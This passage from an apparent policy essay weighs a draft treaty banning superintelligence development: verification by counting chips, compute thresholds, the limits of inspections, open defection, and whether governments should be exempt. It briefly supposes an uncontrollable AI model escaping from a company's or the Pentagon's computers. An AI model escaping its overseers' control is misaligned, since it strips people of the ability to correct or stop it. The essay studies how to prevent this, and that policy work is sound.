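The same arithmetic also supports the skeptics, because inspectors would be much better at catching dangerous runs than small illegal ones. The draft's ban begins at 10^24 calculations, a run that 32 chips could complete in a year, using hardware costing about $1 million. The 16 chips that anyone may keep unmonitored could complete it in two years, and would pass the lower threshold of 10^22 in about a week.

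Inspectors could verify the ban largely by counting chips if dangerous training runs stayed large. But at the historical rate of improvement, a model that takes 3,200 chips to train today would take about 40 after four years. Verification would then depend mostly on the ban on research into better training methods, which is the hardest part to check because a new method might exist only in a few people's notes. Interviews and whistleblowers might reveal a large research program, but probably not a small team that a government wanted to hide.

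Finding the existing chips is also difficult. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding some. They reject remote checks as a substitute for visits, because the technology is immature and owners could refuse to update their chips' software. But visits might expose military or commercial secrets, so a government might object to them even if it did not intend to cheat.

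A country could also break the agreement openly. The draft leaves chips and factories in place, so a member could expel the inspectors and start training at once. Destroying the chips and factories would give everyone else a decade or more of warning, but it would also end most of today's useful AI.

No one has run such a regime, so these arguments rest on costs and trends. They suggest that inspectors could probably find large secret projects for some years after a ban, but that their chances would get worse the longer governments waited to impose one. Scher and colleagues similarly think the agreement would be sufficient if states adopted it soon, but that more chips, better algorithms and secret state projects would weaken it later.

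### An exemption for governments

A ban that exempted governments would be much easier to negotiate. No army would have to admit inspectors, and each state would have to police only its own companies, as in 1856. Governments might also protect model weights better than companies do, and they would have less commercial reason to rush.

Some proposals don't make clear whether they exempt governments. According to its sponsors' summary, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid any "person or entity" from developing superintelligence. American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, so a military laboratory might argue that the ban does not apply to it. The draft treaty clearly covers governments, because it binds the states themselves and treats secret government projects as one of the main threats.

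Whether it makes sense to exempt governments from a ban depends on the danger. Banning only private development removes much of the risk that criminals will buy a model or that a company will grow too powerful. But if nobody can control the system, it hardly matters who owns it. A model that would escape from OpenAI's computers could also escape from the Pentagon's, and outsiders would be less likely to hear about it.

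An exemption could even make the second danger worse. Researchers who could no longer work for companies would have good reason to join government laboratories, and each government would suspect the others of racing ahead in secret. The ban on privateers likewise left merchant ships exposed to warships like the *Alabama*.

Scher and colleagues also address the concern that a ban on everyone would give governments too much power. They admit that officials could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but argue that without a ban, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control between states as safeguards. Shared control would be hard to combine with an exemption for government projects, because a government could not share control of a project it kept secret.
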